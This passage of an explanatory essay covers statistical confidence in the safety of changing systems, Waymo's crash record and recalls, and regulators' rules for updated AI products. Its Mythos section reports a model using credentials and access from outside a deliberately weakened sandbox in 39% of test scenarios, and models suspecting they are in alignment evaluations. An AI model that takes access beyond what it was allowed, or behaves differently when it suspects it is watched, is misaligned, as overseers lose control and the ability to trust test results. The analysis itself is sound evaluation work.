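| 170 million | 92% | 82% |
| 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| 270 million | 95% | 82% |

The last column is based on many more crashes, and it hasn't changed. Each row includes the miles in the rows above, but the total would still have changed if the most recent 100 million miles had been much safer than the first 170 million. Waymo was also adding new areas, including Atlanta, so it may have had to improve somewhat to stay at 82%.

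The rise from 92% to 95% may depend on about three serious crashes. When Waymo published the first set of figures, it said it was driving over 4 million miles a week and preventing about one serious crash every eight days. This implies that human drivers would have had about 40 such crashes in 170 million miles and 64 in 270 million. Waymo's cars would have had 8% of the 40 and 5% of the 64, which is about three in each case. So the percentage may have risen because the cars had few or no serious crashes in the last 100 million miles. Even if they were no safer than before, they had roughly a one in six chance of having none over that distance.

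Zhao and colleagues warn about a similar mistake with disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car during testing. They argue that a company can use a falling trend to plan its work but shouldn't assume the trend will continue when it makes a safety decision.

Waymo's 270 million miles are not comparable to the 275 million that the rule of three requires for deaths. The rule applies to one unchanged system with no deaths on its record, and many versions of Waymo's software drove the 270 million miles.

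An average can also hide a specific fault. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls, issued in November 2026, each covered Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions and was in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. This is the best case for learning from experience, since one car's mistake led to a change in all of them.

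The other recall was about closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars drove into them eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, but California's regulator banned the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent fix and was keeping the system safe by restricting what it could do, which is the idea behind a bounded update.

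A third case shows why a fix needs its own safety record. In 2025, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. Waymo said it had fully deployed a software fix by 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most reported violations came after it.

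Fewer crashes don't show that Waymo has fixed how its cars respond to stopped school buses, because a car can illegally pass hundreds of them without hitting a child. Testing the fix requires counting how many stopped buses the cars encounter and how many they illegally pass. If the cars used to pass one in every 500, then by the rule of three Waymo would need 1,500 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the new rate was lower. A later update to the car's braking or steering could require a new count.

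### Two versions of Mythos

Language models usually change between releases too, and developers rely on test results to compare versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used passwords, files or other access from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

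If the test measures what it is meant to, this is a very large improvement. It is also a good reason not to judge a new version by an old one's record. Anyone who had assumed that Mythos 5.2 would behave like Mythos 5 would have been wrong by a factor of more than 12. The change was for the better, but no one could have predicted that from Mythos 5's score.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5.2 behaves the same way outside a test. Help Net Security reports that it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar in its own experiments. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation,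 a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, but its score doesn't show whether it does. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving, and in 960 of them it considers that it might be in a test. If its good behaviour is the same either way, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate of misbehaviour. If we can rely only on the other 40 tests, the limit is 7.5%. Running more tests of the same kind would help much less than finding tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

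The two findings come from different experiments, so the 96% doesn't show that suspicion caused the drop from 39% to 3.1%. Anthropic could investigate this by comparing scenarios where Mythos 5.2 mentioned a test with those where it didn't, though a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Logs from real use would be better evidence, because agents have less reason to think they are being tested. A company that keeps such logs can check how often its agents use access they shouldn't have.

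### What regulators ask for

Regulators have to decide when a changed system needs a new approval. Manufacturers will avoid useful improvements if every update requires one, but without any re-approval, the original approval will eventually describe a product that nobody uses.

Since December 2022, US law has let a medical device manufacturer ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a device together with a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

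For example, the maker of a program that warns of sepsis might plan to retrain it every six months on recent records. The plan could require each version to detect at least 90% of cases in a set of patients the developers had kept aside, and to raise no more false alarms than the previous version. Adapting the program for newborn babies would fall outside the plan, so the maker would have to apply again.

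In effect, the FDA reviews in advance the tests that each new version must pass, then lets the manufacturer run them. This gives some reason for confidence that a change did no harm, and the calculations about cars depended heavily on that level of confidence. But the confidence is only as good as the tests. If doctors have acted on the sepsis warnings, the recent records may be misleading, and every version could pass while the program got worse.

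The law also limits bio-creep, or gradual decline, from one product to the next. A company that seeks approval by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one has to compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under a plan. This rule doesn't stop a single device from declining through its own updates, so the plan has to prevent that.

Most AI devices the FDA has authorised have no such plan, partly because many reached the market before the law changed. A company that expects to release only one or two new versions may also find it simpler to apply to the FDA for each one.

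The European Union's AI Act (2024) takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in certain products. The provider has to show that such a system meets the Act's requirements, and under Article 43(4) has to show it again after a "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment.

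Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. A bank that trains its lending model only on people the model approved has this problem, because it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. During 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would apply to it.

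The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is stricter. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers models that learn before approval and then stay fixed, but not models that learn during flight. A manufacturer can use flight data to train a better model on the ground, but then has to show that the new version is safe. This means the safety record applies to a known version, but the system improves more slowly.

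US federal regulators don't approve a driverless car's software before it goes on the road. They rely mainly on recalls, and the school-bus investigation shows a weakness of that system. The formal investigation of Waymo's claim that it had fixed the problem opened almost a year after Waymo made the claim.

All of these arrangements are harder to apply to an agent that changes with every conversation, because nobody decides when to release a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that evaluators state how long they expect their results to stay valid and what would trigger a new test. It also expects accidents to become harder to explain, because investigators would have to work out whether the original training, the later learning or both caused them.

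The shop could adopt both ideas with little effort. It could write on its January test report that the result expires after 50 new notes or three months, whichever comes first, and save a dated copy of the notes each time it runs the test. If improper refunds later rose, it could rerun the test on the saved copies to find which batch of notes caused the problem.
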